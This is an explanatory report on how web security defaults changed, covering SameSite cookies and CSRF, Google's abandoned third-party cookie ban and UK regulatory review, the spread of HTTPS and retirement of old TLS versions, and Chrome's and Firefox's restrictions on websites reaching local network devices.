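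The same researchers then looked for attacks that Lax does not stop. On the 1,000 most popular sites, 10.3% of the requests that appeared to change something used GET, so Lax would not withhold the cookie. They tested 264 of these and managed to forge seven. They also tested 602 POST requests and managed to forge nine by rewriting them as GET requests, including some on PayPal and IMDb.

Some sites still accept GET requests in place of POST, the practice behind that second weakness. In *When POST Becomes GET*, Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026) tested the 10,000 most popular sites without logging in. On 407 of them, at least one POST request produced an equivalent response after they converted it to a GET. That is 12.7% of the 3,200 sites where their crawler recorded any POST requests. These sites are not necessarily vulnerable, since a search form, for example, can safely accept either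 method.

Chrome's two-minute exception is probably a larger gap. An attacker who can make a website log the user in again gets a fresh cookie and another two minutes. Khodayari and Pellegrino found six login services, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, that would log users in again without any action on their part. Almost half of the 10,000 most popular sites used at least one of the six.

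Web frameworks can also undo a browser's default. According to Khodayari and Pellegrino, six of 25 popular frameworks labelled new cookies None unless the developer specified something else. A website built with one of them could lose Chrome's protection without anyone having decided to opt out.

Filippo concludes that the Lax default "has mostly failed" and does not count it as an effective defence against CSRF. That is fair for the web as a whole, since developers can't assume that every visitor's browser has the default. It slightly understates the protection in Chrome, where an attacker now needs a recent login or a website that misuses GET. Filippo recommends that servers check `Sec-Fetch-Site`, a browser header that shows whether a request came from the same site. All major browsers have sent it since 2023, and version 1.25 of the Go programming language includes a ready-made check.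 This makes websites and their frameworks responsible for the defence again, but developers don't have to add a token to every form. Chrome has separate limits on attacks that use a visitor's browser to reach a device on the local network.

### Google's plan to end third-party cookies

Advertisers could accept the `Lax` default because they could opt out of it. A third-party cookie comes from a domain other than the site the user is visiting. If an advertising company has code on both a news site and a shop, its cookie lets it recognize the same browser on both. The company can then choose ads based on what the person viewed and check whether an ad led to a purchase. To keep this working in Chrome, the company only had to label the cookie `SameSite=None` and `Secure`. In July 2025, nearly all third-party cookies were labeled `None`, according to Web Almanac.

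A ban on third-party cookies would have left no such way out. In August 2019 Google launched the Privacy Sandbox, a set of browser features meant to handle advertising tasks with less tracking. In January 2020 it said that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. Most of the dates below come from *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel, 2026), and the date of the first delay comes from Cookiebot, which sells cookie consent software.

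| Date | Google's plan |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | End third-party cookies within two years |
| June 2021 | First delay |
| July 2022 | Second delay, to the second half of 2024 |
| January 2024 | Chrome restricts the cookies for 1% of users |
| April 2024 | Third delay, past the end of 2024 |
| July 2024 | Google drops the ban and proposes a prompt that lets users choose |
| April 2025 | Google drops the prompt too |
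| October 2025 | Google confirms continued support and marks most of the replacement features for removal |

Apple moved much faster. In March 2020, Safari became the first mainstream browser to fully block third-party cookies by default, as MacRumors' *Safari in New Versions of iOS and macOS Includes Full Third-Party Cookie* (2020) reported. This was a smaller change for Safari because, since its first version, it had let third parties set cookies only if they already had some, according to WebKit, the project behind its engine. Firefox and Brave also restrict third-party cookies by default, but Chrome users have to turn on most such protection themselves.

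### The UK competition authority and the old default

Google makes Chrome and sells advertising on other companies' websites. Its domains set cookies on at least a third of the sites in the Web Almanac survey. If Chrome had blocked third-party cookies, competing advertising companies would have lost much of their ability to track people across websites, while Google could still have learned from what people did on Search and YouTube. The Privacy Sandbox would also have moved tasks such as choosing advertisements and measuring purchases into the browser, so competitors would have depended on tools that Google designed.

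The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating in January 2021. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google, including one not to design the new features in a way that favoured its own advertising business. Google also committed to wait at least 60 days after notifying the CMA before removing third-party cookies, so that the CMA could intervene if its concerns remained.

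These commitments helped to prolong the old default, which left Chrome users open to tracking. Google needed to satisfy the CMA before it could block third-party cookies, but it could leave them on for as long as it liked. Satisfying the CMA also took time. The replacement features did not become generally available until 2023, and the 1% test meant to show their effects on competition began in January 2024. When Google announced the third delay that April, it said the CMA needed enough time to review the results.

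The CMA nevertheless had good reasons to be cautious. Its concern was competition, and a ban that drove Google's advertising competitors out of business would have been hard to reverse. Apple's ban did not raise the same concern, because Apple had a much smaller stake in advertising on other companies' websites. The privacy benefits of Google's replacements were also uncertain, and a quick switch could have replaced one form of tracking with another that Google controlled. Beugin and colleagues note that academic researchers found ways the new features could leak information, and that other browser makers published critical analyses.

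The CMA was only part of the reason for the delay. Google's first postponement came eight months before the commitments took effect, after considerable objections from the industry. The replacements also failed to gain wide adoption. Beugin and colleagues tracked 13 of them using Chrome's usage data and crawls of the 100,000 most popular websites. Only five appeared in more than 11.7% of page loads, and adoption had levelled off by the third quarter of 2024.

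Google kept third-party cookies on after the CMA released it from its commitments in October 2025, which suggests that the commitments were not the only obstacle to a ban. The evidence is weak, though, because by then Google had already abandoned the plan and was retiring most of the features that would have made a ban tolerable to advertisers.

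## Web encryption: the spread of HTTPS and the end of old TLS versions

Google could change Chrome's cookie rules by itself, but encryption works only if both the browser and the web server support it. Two migrations required changes to both. The first was from plain HTTP to its encrypted form, HTTPS. Chrome loaded fewer than half of its pages over HTTPS in 2015 and nearly all of them by about 2020. The second was away from TLS 1.0 and 1.1, two old versions of the encryption protocol. Mainstream browsers no longer use these versions, but many servers still accept them.

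### What TLS protects

Without encryption, anyone on the network between a browser and a website, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can read and change the pages. TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts the connection between two programs, and HTTPS is ordinary web traffic sent over a TLS connection. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) explains that HTTPS also lets the browser check that it has reached the right server. The server presents a certificate, a file in which an organization that the browser trusts confirms who controls the domain name.

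Even with TLS, an eavesdropper can often see the name of the website and the size of the messages. TLS also doesn't stop attacks launched from other websites, such as the forged bank transfer.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), Google's announcement of a new Chrome warning, describes how an attacker on the network can hijack a single unencrypted page load and send the user to a malicious page. Attackers have broken into devices this way. The user may never notice the unencrypted step, because many HTTP addresses immediately redirect to HTTPS.

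### Why a server that accepts an old version can remain exposed

A browser and server choose a TLS version at the start of each connection. The browser's first message, which is unencrypted, lists the versions and ciphers (encryption methods) it supports, and the server picks from the list. If a server accepts every version from TLS 1.0 to 1.3, a modern browser should therefore connect with 1.3.

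An attacker can sometimes interfere with the choice of protocol version. POODLE, an attack from 2014, exploited the way browsers retried failed connections with SSL 3, the predecessor of TLS. By making connections fail, an attacker could force two programs onto SSL 3 and then decrypt part of what they sent. This worked even on modern programs that would otherwise have chosen TLS, as long as both still accepted SSL 3.

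Some servers select weak encryption even without interference from an attacker. Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2018), in *Coming of Age*, found that the website of a large Iranian bank selected RC4, a broken cipher, when the browser also offered much stronger ones. It switched to a modern cipher only when they removed RC4 from the list of ciphers offered. Old code that hardly anyone uses may also contain undiscovered flaws.

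### How far HTTPS has spread

Felt and colleagues combined usage data from Chrome and Firefox with scans of web servers. By February 2017, people on desktop computers loaded most of their pages over HTTPS, and the share had risen by more than ten percentage points in 2016. That share varied widely by country. Chrome users on Windows loaded 63% of pages over HTTPS in the United States, 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea.

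These percentages depend on how people browse. Suppose someone searches on Google, which uses HTTPS, and visits nine unencrypted pages from the results. If they open each page in a new tab, 10% of their page loads are encrypted. If they go back to the results after each visit, about half are, even though they visited the same websites in the same order.

The share of websites using HTTPS lagged well behind the share of page loads using it, because a few popular sites account for much of what people view. In February 2017, 40% of roughly a million sites supported HTTPS, but only 10% redirected visitors to it automatically. A year later, most page views were encrypted, which Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) still attributed to a minority of popular sites.

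The gap has since narrowed, but the answer still depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Pages loaded in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (about 2020) |
| Pages loaded in Firefox, worldwide | Below 30% | About 80% (five years later) |
| Popular websites that redirect to HTTPS | Under 7% (August 2015) | 80% (June 2026) |
| Requests from people on Cloudflare's network | 98.2% (third quarter of 2025) | 98.9% (third quarter of 2026) |

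The Chrome figures come from Thompson, Acer and colleagues, who say progress has largely stopped since 2020. ISRG's *10 years*, a retrospective by the nonprofit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, gives the Firefox figures and describes a similar plateau. The two browsers have different users and collect data differently, which may explain part of the gap between their figures. In 2017, for example, only 0.7% of users of the regular version of Firefox had agreed to share usage data, while Chrome collected it unless users opted out.

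*Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) reports that 658,038 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded to Helme's crawler redirected to HTTPS. About 20% did not, although some of those sites support HTTPS without redirecting to it. The insecure share of page loads in Chrome had already fallen below 10% around 2020.

Much of the remaining HTTP traffic in Chrome goes to private addresses, such as a company's internal pages or the settings page of a home router. When Thompson, Acer and colleagues left these out, the HTTPS share rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. Private sites lag because an address such as 192.168.0.1, which millions of home networks use, has no single owner to whom a certificate authority could issue a certificate.

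Automated programs also use HTTPS less often than people do. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses Cloudflare's data to report that 88.3% of automated requests used HTTPS in the third quarter of 2026, about ten percentage points below the human share. Browser warnings can't change this behavior because no one sees them when a program makes the request.

### What moved websites to HTTPS

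A website needs a certificate before it can offer HTTPS. Most owners used to have to buy one and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt, which began in 2015, provides free certificates and lets software request and renew them automatically. It had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Aas (2025) reports in *A Note from our Executive Director* that it serves more than 700 million websites. Felt and colleagues credited much of the early growth in HTTPS among less popular sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace that had added HTTPS for their customers.

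Free certificates can't explain the growth among the largest sites, whose owners could always afford to pay. Google tracked 100 highly popular websites other than its own, and the share that redirected to HTTPS rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. Felt and colleagues attributed this to public demand and to features that browsers offer only on encrypted pages, such as service workers, which are scripts that let a website work offline. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them, and they come from people whose employers had promoted HTTPS.

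Google also gave encrypted pages a slight advantage in its search ranking, which it called "a very lightweight signal". There is little evidence that this had an effect. Search Engine Roundtable's *Moz Report* (2016) found that about a quarter of top-ten results for some 10,000 searches in January 2016 were HTTPS pages. However, in December 2015 Google had started listing the HTTPS version of pages available over both HTTP and HTTPS, so the figure partly reflects how Google displayed its results and does not show that websites had changed anything to rank higher.

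In early 2017, Firefox and Chrome began to warn people who entered passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages. By then most desktop page loads already used HTTPS, so the warnings can't have caused the earlier rise, except perhaps among site owners who acted on advance notice.

Browser warnings may have done more for smaller websites. About 100,000 of the million sites that Felt and colleagues scanned in February 2017 redirected to HTTPS. Helme counted 528,498 in a similar list in March 2020. Chrome extended its "Not secure" label to all HTTP pages between those two counts. But Let's Encrypt was growing and hosting companies were automating certificates then too, and nobody withheld the warnings from some sites for comparison.

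Hosting companies now control much of what a website does by default. Cloudflare handles traffic for 44% of the sites that answered Helme's crawler. In the second part of the survey, Helme found that 44% of responding sites had adopted encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, mainly because Cloudflare and Google turned it on. Most site owners probably did nothing. Automated certificates have also become common, and the same part of the survey found that Let's Encrypt and Google's certificate service together issued 77% of the certificates in the sample.

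### Chrome's 2026 warning

In 2022 Google released a Chrome setting called "Always Use Secure Connections", which was off by default. With it on, Chrome tries HTTPS first and asks the user's permission before opening a site without encryption. In October 2025 Google promised to turn the setting on by default for public websites a year later, in Chrome 154.

Chrome kept to the schedule. Earlier in 2026, it turned the warning on for the more than one billion people who had chosen its enhanced protection mode. On 21 October, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that the warning was on by default for everyone. The change was meant to fix two weaknesses in the older label, which appeared only after the browser had sent and received unencrypted data and never appeared on addresses that redirected immediately.

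Google limited how often Chrome warns users about insecure sites. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the main exceptions. Chrome does not warn about private addresses, and it does not repeat the warning for a site the user has allowed unless they have not visited it for at least two weeks. Users can also turn the warnings off.

According to Google's early data, nearly 95% of desktop users don't see the warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see it three or more times. It is too early to say whether the warning has moved websites to HTTPS. In a trial a year earlier, 95% of users saw fewer than three warnings a week, which is compatible with the new figures even if no website has changed. Before the launch, Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Many could have switched without much trouble but had never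 given it attention. If their sites improve, it will be hard to tell whether the deadline or Google's contact with them was the cause.

Web traffic has had a secure option since at least February 1995, when SSL 2 came out. A major browser made encryption the default for public sites more than 31 years later, when HTTPS already carried nearly all of that browser's traffic. HTTP has no removal date.

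### The attacks on TLS 1.0 and the first workarounds

TLS 1.0 dates from January 1999 and TLS 1.1 from April 2006. TLS 1.2, which supports much stronger ciphers, followed in August 2008. Hardly anyone could use it for several years because the main browsers only added support between August 2013 and February 2014.

Researchers published BEAST, the first famous attack on TLS 1.0, in 2011. It let someone on the network decrypt data a browser sent if the connection used CBC, a common encryption method. TLS 1.1 fixed the underlying weakness. Browser makers also found a way to block the attack without changing versions, so websites could stay on TLS 1.0.

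The Lucky 13 attack of 2013 affected CBC in newer TLS versions too, and developers again responded with patches. Kotzias and colleagues saw no clear drop in the use of CBC after either attack. Both were difficult to carry out, and most people had nothing better to switch to.

To avoid BEAST, experts encouraged server operators to use RC4, which does not rely on CBC. But in 2013 researchers published attacks on RC4 that, unlike BEAST, could not be fixed by patching one side of the connection. Kotzias and colleagues think the combined weaknesses of CBC and RC4 helped push people to TLS 1.2.

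Heartbleed shows that operators can move much faster when a fix does not affect compatibility. This bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let outsiders read a server's memory. By one estimate, it affected at least 23.7% of servers when it became public in April 2014. Within a month, fewer than 2% were still vulnerable. Operators could install the corrected library without locking out old browsers, which they could not do when turning off TLS 1.0.

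The case for retiring TLS 1.1 was less clear-cut. DigiCert (2018), a certificate company, wrote that TLS 1.1 had no known protocol flaws but still allowed weak ciphers. It also had few users, since most software went straight from 1.0 to 1.2. Browser makers retired it together with TLS 1.0.

### Deadlines, use and support

The payment-card industry set the first firm deadline. Its security standard, PCI DSS, applies to every business that processes card payments. The industry's standards council told merchants to stop using SSL and TLS 1.0 by the end of June 2016, but in December 2015 it postponed the deadline to the end of June 2018. From then on, merchants needed at least TLS 1.1, and preferably 1.2.

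In October 2018 the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge jointly announced that they would drop support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. All mainstream browsers had done so by March 2021, according to *Old TLS versions* (Kopriva, 2021). That same month the Internet's main standards body formally deprecated both versions in RFC 8996.

The figures for use and support look very different:

| Date | What had happened | Use of TLS 1.0 | Servers that accepted TLS 1.0 |
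|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | BEAST became public the year before | Nearly 100% of connections | No figure |
| Early 2018 | The card deadline was a few months away | 2.8% of connections | 88–91% of popular HTTPS sites |
| March 2021 | Browsers had removed it, and RFC 8996 came out | No figure | 50% of web servers |
| December 2024 | Nearly four years had passed since RFC 8996 | No figure | About 22% of web servers |
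| June 2026 | More than five years had passed since RFC 8996 | 106 of 647,000 popular sites | No figure |

Kotzias and colleagues measured use by recording the opening messages of 319 billion connections, mostly from universities and research institutions in North America. TLS 1.0 declined steadily over the six years. The insecure share had therefore fallen below 10% by February 2018, within seven years of BEAST and about four years after the main browsers began supporting TLS 1.2.

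The 2018 support figures come from SSL Pulse, a monthly survey of about 150,000 popular sites. *Deprecating early TLS for a safer Internet* reports that 90.6% of sites still accepted the old version in January, and DigiCert gives 88% for March. Fewer than 3% of connections used that version at the time.

The drop in TLS 1.0 support from 50% to 22% probably overstates the progress. The figures come from *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024), which used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Kopriva counted every internet address that responded on the port used for HTTPS and found that only 44% supported TLS 1.2. Many evidently had no recorded TLS version, which lowered every percentage. For every two addresses that supported TLS 1.2, one still supported TLS 1.0. Support for TLS 1.3 was about 25% in both March 2021 and early 2024, although it was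 spreading quickly elsewhere, which suggests that what Shodan counted had changed.

Helme's crawler offers modern TLS versions and records which version each server picks. His 2026 figure therefore counts only the 106 sites that chose TLS 1.0 anyway, presumably because they had nothing better, down from 512 in 2022. It excludes sites that prefer TLS 1.3 but also accept 1.0. Sun (2026), in *The World's #1 Website Still Runs TLS 1.0*, tested which versions sites accept and reported in May that half of the ten most visited websites still allowed both old versions.

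### Card contracts and browser removal

TLS 1.0 use probably declined mainly because browsers added TLS 1.2 in 2013 and 2014. Browsers and servers normally use the newest version they share, so when a server added TLS 1.2, visitors with modern browsers stopped using TLS 1.0 even if the server still supported it. The use of modern ciphers that require TLS 1.2 began to climb sharply in late 2013, just as browser support arrived. The 2018 card deadline and the 2020 browser removal can't have caused most of the decline, because they came after it.

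The card industry's plans may still have helped in the later years, as merchants prepared for a deadline they had known about since 2015. The postponement of that deadline could have been a good test of this, but none of the surveys separates merchants from other sites, and the connection data end before the final deadline.

The rule required servers to refuse the old version, which no browser could make them do, and a merchant who ignored it risked trouble with the banks and card companies that handled its payments. It did not apply to a newspaper or a university that took no payments, so a high overall share of servers accepting TLS 1.0 in early 2018 is compatible with good compliance among merchants.

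Browsers' removal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 applied to every website at once, but only sites that supported nothing newer lost their visitors and had to upgrade. Sites that accepted both old and new versions were unaffected, because their visitors were already using the new ones. That would explain why Kopriva found almost the same level of support for the old versions in March 2021 as six months earlier, after browsers had dropped them. People with up-to-date browsers were still safe from attacks that relied on those versions, whatever the server accepted.

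A browser maker that removes an old TLS version alone risks losing users. Kotzias and colleagues point out that people may switch browsers if a website stops working in one but still opens in another. If browser makers remove the version on the same date, the site fails in all of their browsers, which reduces that risk and gives the site's owner a stronger reason to fix it.

Mozilla had earlier removed an insecure cipher, RC4, from Firefox in stages. In February 2015 Firefox stopped offering RC4 unless a connection had failed without it. In May it limited RC4 to a list of approved sites, and in January 2016 it removed the cipher. The share of connections using RC4 fell from 60% in August 2013 to almost zero by March 2018. Servers had started to abandon RC4 about 18 months before browsers began to remove it, so here too removal came after much of the decline.

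### The servers and devices that remain

Many operators keep old TLS versions enabled to support old clients. Phones running Android 2.3, for instance, support nothing newer than TLS 1.0. In 2018 they made up about 0.3% of Android devices, or around six million phones. *Deprecating early TLS for a safer Internet* also lists old Java programs, monitoring equipment and some payment terminals that are expensive to replace among these clients. Old software can stay in use for a long time. Of the connections that Kotzias and colleagues could analyse, about 22% came from programs whose opening message had looked the same for more than 1,200 days.

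Reliance on an old TLS version often goes unnoticed until something breaks. A reader of Kopriva's 2021 post described a client whose postal meter stopped working after a firewall update interfered with TLS 1.0 traffic. The reader made an exception for that one device.

Other servers accept old versions because nobody maintains them. Cyentia's *Weaving a Safer Web* found that 67% of servers running older TLS versions also had significant problems with basic software updates. Some of the addresses in Kopriva's counts belong to small devices, such as home routers, that serve little more than a settings page. Their owners may not know the page is reachable from the internet.

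Some servers that accept old protocol versions are eventually retired because of their age. Kopriva (2025), in *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025*, reported that the number of web servers accepting SSL 3 fell from almost two million to a little over one million during 2025, eleven years after the POODLE attack had made the protocol unsafe to use.

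## Websites reaching local devices: Chrome's two attempts at a restriction

Makers of home routers, printers and desktop programs often assume that only people nearby can reach their products. But a public website can use a visitor's browser to send requests into the visitor's own network. Google tried twice to restrict this in Chrome. Its first design, Private Network Access, required each device to approve such requests, and Google suspended it in October 2024 after almost four years of work. The second, Local Network Access, asks the user for permission instead, and it reached Chrome's users a year later.

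### How a web page reaches a home router

The browser's same-origin policy stops a script from one origin (a combination of protocol, domain name and port) from reading another origin's replies unless that origin allows it. The script can still send many kinds of request, so a malicious page can send a router a forged command, like the forged bank transfer, even though it can't read the reply.

DNS rebinding lets the page see the answer too. DNS is the system that translates domain names into IP addresses, and the owner of a domain controls what it returns. Van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis, sets out the attack. Suppose someone at home opens a page on `evil.example` over plain HTTP:

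1. The browser looks up the name. The attacker's DNS server returns the public address of the attacker's web server and marks the answer as valid for a very short time.
2. The browser loads the page, which contains a script.
3. The script waits for the answer to expire, then requests something else from `evil.example`.
4. The browser looks up the name again. This time the DNS server returns 192.168.1.1, an address that many home routers use.
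5. The browser sends the request to the router. The protocol, name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats the reply as part of the attacker's website and lets the script read it.

The script can now access the router's settings page like any user on the home network. If the router still has its factory password, the script can log in and change the DNS settings so that later visits to a bank's website lead to a fake one. *Private Network Access update* (Rigoudy and Luo, 2021) reported that forged requests to routers and other local devices had affected hundreds of thousands of users.

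### An attack older than most of the devices

In 1996, researchers at Princeton described a version of the attack that used Java programs in web pages. *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2007) showed that the usual defence, in which browsers keep using the first address they receive for a name, no longer worked because plug-ins such as Flash did their own lookups. An attacker could temporarily hijack 100,000 IP addresses for less than $100.

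Makers of individual programs then fixed the problem one at a time. In 2017 Tavis Ormandy found that a website could use rebinding to run code on the computers of people using Transmission, a file-sharing program. Van Ieperen notes a similar flaw in MCP Inspector, a debugging tool for MCP servers. MCP's SDKs have also had to add the `Origin` check, which protects a program only if developers write it carefully. The check in ASUS's driver software, for example, accepted any website whose name contained the company's address.

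Browser makers were slow to protect all these programs at once. In 2021, a participant in *Private Network Access (aka CORS-RFC1918)*, the W3C TAG's web standards review of Google's first design, remarked that there had been no other proposals to address the problem for a very long time. One difficulty is that legitimate websites also connect to local devices and programs. Plex's public website, for example, plays films from a media server in the user's home, and some companies' login pages contact a security program on the employee's computer.

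### Private Network Access: the device decides

In November 2020, Google asked for feedback on its first design, which had two parts. The first part allowed only pages loaded over HTTPS to send requests to private addresses. This alone should have stopped the attack described above, because the attacker's page has to use the same protocol as the router, which is usually plain HTTP.

The second part covered requests from HTTPS pages. Before sending one, Chrome would send the device a short request for permission, called a preflight, with the header `Access-Control-Request-Private-Network: true`. The device had to reply with a matching header that allowed the request, as Chrome's *Private Network Access* (2022) explains. A printer made before the header existed would not send that reply, so Chrome would block websites from reaching it, including the manufacturer's own.

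Both parts ran late:

| Date | HTTPS rule | Device approval |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2021 | Google moves the start from Chrome 92 to 93, then to 94 | |
| September 2021 | The rule starts in Chrome 94, but websites can register for a temporary exemption | |
| November 2021 | | Google proposes to start sending preflights |
| March 2022 | | Google withdraws them after problems in Chrome 98 |
| August 2022 | Google moves the end of the exemptions to Chrome 109 | |
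| January 2023 | The end moves to Chrome 114 | |
| March 2023 | The end moves to Chrome 117 | |
| October 2024 | Exemptions are still available | Google suspends enforcement, which was due in Chrome 130 |

Rigoudy made the proposal in November 2021, and The Record's *Chrome will limit access to private networks, citing security reasons* reported that the feature would arrive in the first half of 2022. A later notice, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, described a plan to refuse requests unless the device replied properly, with another temporary exemption from Chrome 109 to 112.

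Websites struggled with the HTTPS rule because browsers block mixed content, which is plain-HTTP material that an HTTPS page tries to load. A website that moved to HTTPS to satisfy the new rule could no longer contact a router or camera that supported only HTTP. The device could not easily switch to HTTPS too, since it usually had no way to get a certificate. In *Private Network Access update*, Luo gave this difficulty as the reason for extending the exemptions.

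Google then added a permission prompt that let an HTTPS page contact a plain-HTTP device, though the device still had to approve the request. The prompt became generally available in Chrome 124, according to Chrome's *The Private Network Access (PNA) for non-secure contexts deprecation trial is ending*.

Chrome's *Private Network Access on hold* (2024) announced the suspension on 9 October. It cited "a number of compatibility problems" without listing them. The HTTPS rule stayed in force, and Google had recently extended it to the address 0.0.0.0, which had been overlooked in the specification. Google said it was considering additional permissions as an alternative.

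### Local Network Access: the user decides

Thompson (2025) announced the replacement, Local Network Access, in *Intent to Prototype* on 6 March 2025. Chrome sorts addresses into the user's own machine, the local network and the public internet. A public website needs the user's permission to contact the machine or the local network, and a website on the local network needs permission to contact the machine. Chrome checks the IP address it actually connects to, so an attacker cannot avoid the permission prompt by changing the address behind a domain name.

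Only HTTPS pages can request permission. Once the user agrees, Chrome lets the page contact a plain-HTTP device if Chrome can identify the destination as local in advance. According to Chrome's June 2025 announcement, Chrome can do this if the page uses a numeric private address or a name ending in `.local`, or if the developer labels the request as local.

Under the first design, a router that never approved anything would have been safe from these requests whatever its owner clicked. The new design gives up that protection. Chao (2025), who asked the W3C to review it on Google's behalf, acknowledged that the device's approval would no longer be required but expected the simpler version to be easier to release, writing that "sites are much easier to update than devices."

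### Chrome 142 and its exemptions

Chrome 142 introduced the prompt in October 2025. In June Google was aiming for Chrome 140, and in September for Chrome 141, so the new design was also delayed, but only by a couple of months.

Thompson's launch notice estimated that Chrome would still block local requests as mixed content on at most 0.004% of page loads, despite the exemptions and even if users granted permission. The estimate did not include requests that worked after the user clicked "Allow" or failed because the user refused.

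Company administrators can approve particular websites in advance so that employees don't see the prompt. Entering an asterisk approves all websites, which restores the old behaviour. Microsoft describes another setting that turns off the restrictions altogether in its Edge browser, which is built on the same code as Chrome. Microsoft meant to remove this setting after version 146 but has kept it until at least version 152.

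The prompt also doesn't appear in Android apps that display web pages through WebView, a built-in version of Chrome's engine. Apps can't grant new types of permission through WebView, so it allows local requests automatically. Android's *Local network permission* describes a separate permission for apps, which would cover any web pages they display.

Google left WebSockets for later. These connections stay open so that a page and a server can exchange messages in both directions. Google planned to restrict local WebSockets in Chrome 144 but moved this to Chrome 147, citing "holidays and enterprise concerns" in *Intent to Extend Experiment*, a notice from its Chromestatus service. It had also revived the temporary exemption for websites without HTTPS, and then moved the exemption's end from Chrome 146 to Chrome 152 to give sites with local WebSockets more time.

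In February 2026 Chao reported that about 0.1% of usage involved local WebSockets, a share that had been steady for months. He thought fraud-detection scripts inflated it. Google had already tried the restriction on half of Chrome's beta users. The restriction took effect in Chrome 147 in April, as Visualware (2026), a maker of network testing software, told its customers.

### The Meta and Yandex disclosure

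In June 2025, while Google was preparing the launch, researchers disclosed that Meta and the Russian technology company Yandex had been tracking Android users through local connections. Both companies offer scripts that website owners install to measure visits and advertising. When someone opened a website with one of these scripts on a phone, the script contacted the company's app, such as Instagram, which was listening for connections on the same phone. This linked the person's browsing to a more permanent identity, even if they had cleared their cookies or were using incognito mode.

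Roughly a quarter of the million most popular websites used Meta's script in 2024, according to van Ieperen. Both companies stopped the tracking around the time of the disclosure, and browser makers blocked the ports they had used. Private Network Access would not have prevented the tracking, because the app acted as the local device and could have approved the requests itself.

The disclosure can't have inspired Google's second design, which Thompson had announced three months earlier. He said that developers' feedback on the first design had motivated the switch. Van Ieperen suggests that the disclosure sped up adoption, pointing out that Google announced the prompt to web developers within days. But Google already had a version ready for testing in Chrome 138 by then, so it must have started work before the disclosure.

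Google used the disclosure to argue for its plan, with Chao telling the W3C that the work was important for preventing similar tracking. But there is no sign that the disclosure sped up the launch, which came two versions later than he expected that month. The first release also did not cover WebRTC, the feature for calls and other direct connections, which Meta had used for its tracking. If Meta's tracking had set Google's priorities, WebRTC would probably have come first. The disclosure may still have helped the plan survive complaints from developers, which the schedule would not show.

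The disclosure had a clearer effect on Mozilla. Mozilla's task for local network restrictions had been open for about seven years, and it shows that Mozilla meant to follow Google's change of design. Maya (2026), a Firefox engineer, said in a talk that the scale of the tracking made Mozilla act at once, first by blocking the ports and then by adopting Local Network Access as the long-term fix. The restriction reached Firefox's daily test version in August 2025, two months after the disclosure.

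### Chrome, Firefox and Safari in 2026

Firefox's release did not go smoothly either. Mozilla first turned the prompt on in version 147 for users who had chosen strict tracking protection, and planned to include everyone by version 149. The release notes for version 150 announced that all users now had the prompt, but LWN (2026) reported that Mozilla removed the statement a day later. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) then described a gradual desktop rollout from version 151 to 153.

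| Browser | Most local requests | Local WebSockets |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Prompt since version 142 (October 2025) | Prompt since version 147 (April 2026) |
| Firefox on desktop | Prompt for all users since version 153 (mid-2026) | Prompt since version 154 |
| Safari | No prompt as of July 2026 | No prompt as of July 2026 |

CyberInsider confirms the two Firefox versions, and the WebSocket change also affects Firefox for Android, according to Mozilla's record of the change. Chrome rejects local requests from pages that do not use HTTPS, while Firefox shows a prompt. Mozilla chose the prompt so that it could see what would break before becoming stricter.

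Apple has started work on Local Network Access. Its task *Enable Local Network Access by default* (Gower, 2025) dates from 26 June 2025, about three weeks after the disclosure. In July 2026, Gower proposed code for the basic check in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* and wrote that no permission prompt existed yet.

Google is still working on the restriction. Chrome Platform Status lists a change in Chrome 154 that applies the permission to large downloads that continue in the background. It also lists a feature, pending review, that would let HTTPS pages open WebSockets to plain-HTTP devices by name. Websites that need this feature have been relying on the temporary exemption, which was due to end with Chrome 152. Google does not seem to have announced a further extension.

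Eighteen years passed between the 2007 paper and the launch of Local Network Access in Chrome 142, or 14 if the HTTPS rule of 2021 counts. Users could first turn on the new prompt in Chrome 138, only about four months before it became the default.

### Who asks for local access

Van Ieperen used Chrome to visit the 45,000 most popular websites, taken from a December 2025 list, and find out which ones contact the visitor's machine or network. He recorded the underlying network traffic as well as ordinary web requests, and counted 73 attempts at local access. Most came from bot-detection scripts, sites trying to reach an installed program, or mistakes. For example, a Colombian government website tried to load its images from a private address that its developers had apparently left in the code.

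An earlier study by Kuchhal and Li found 116 such websites among the top 100,000 in 2020 and 90 in 2021. Van Ieperen's crawl probably missed some because it ran on Linux servers, and the websites in the earlier study that looked for signs of fraud did so only on Windows machines. Crawlers also tend to miss what happens when people log in. Ericlaw (2023), in *Web Weirdness*, noticed that the login page of Fidelity Investments tried to connect to ports that remote-control programs use on the visitor's own computer. Visitors to such a page now see a request to "access other apps and services on this device".

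Few people can judge such a request. Maya said prompts on Citibank's website alarmed some Firefox users, although the bank had been checking customers' machines for years. Others saw prompts on Reddit and Discord because a network fault had diverted an ordinary request to a local address. Plex users had to renew permission every hour, an interval Mozilla planned to extend to 24 hours.

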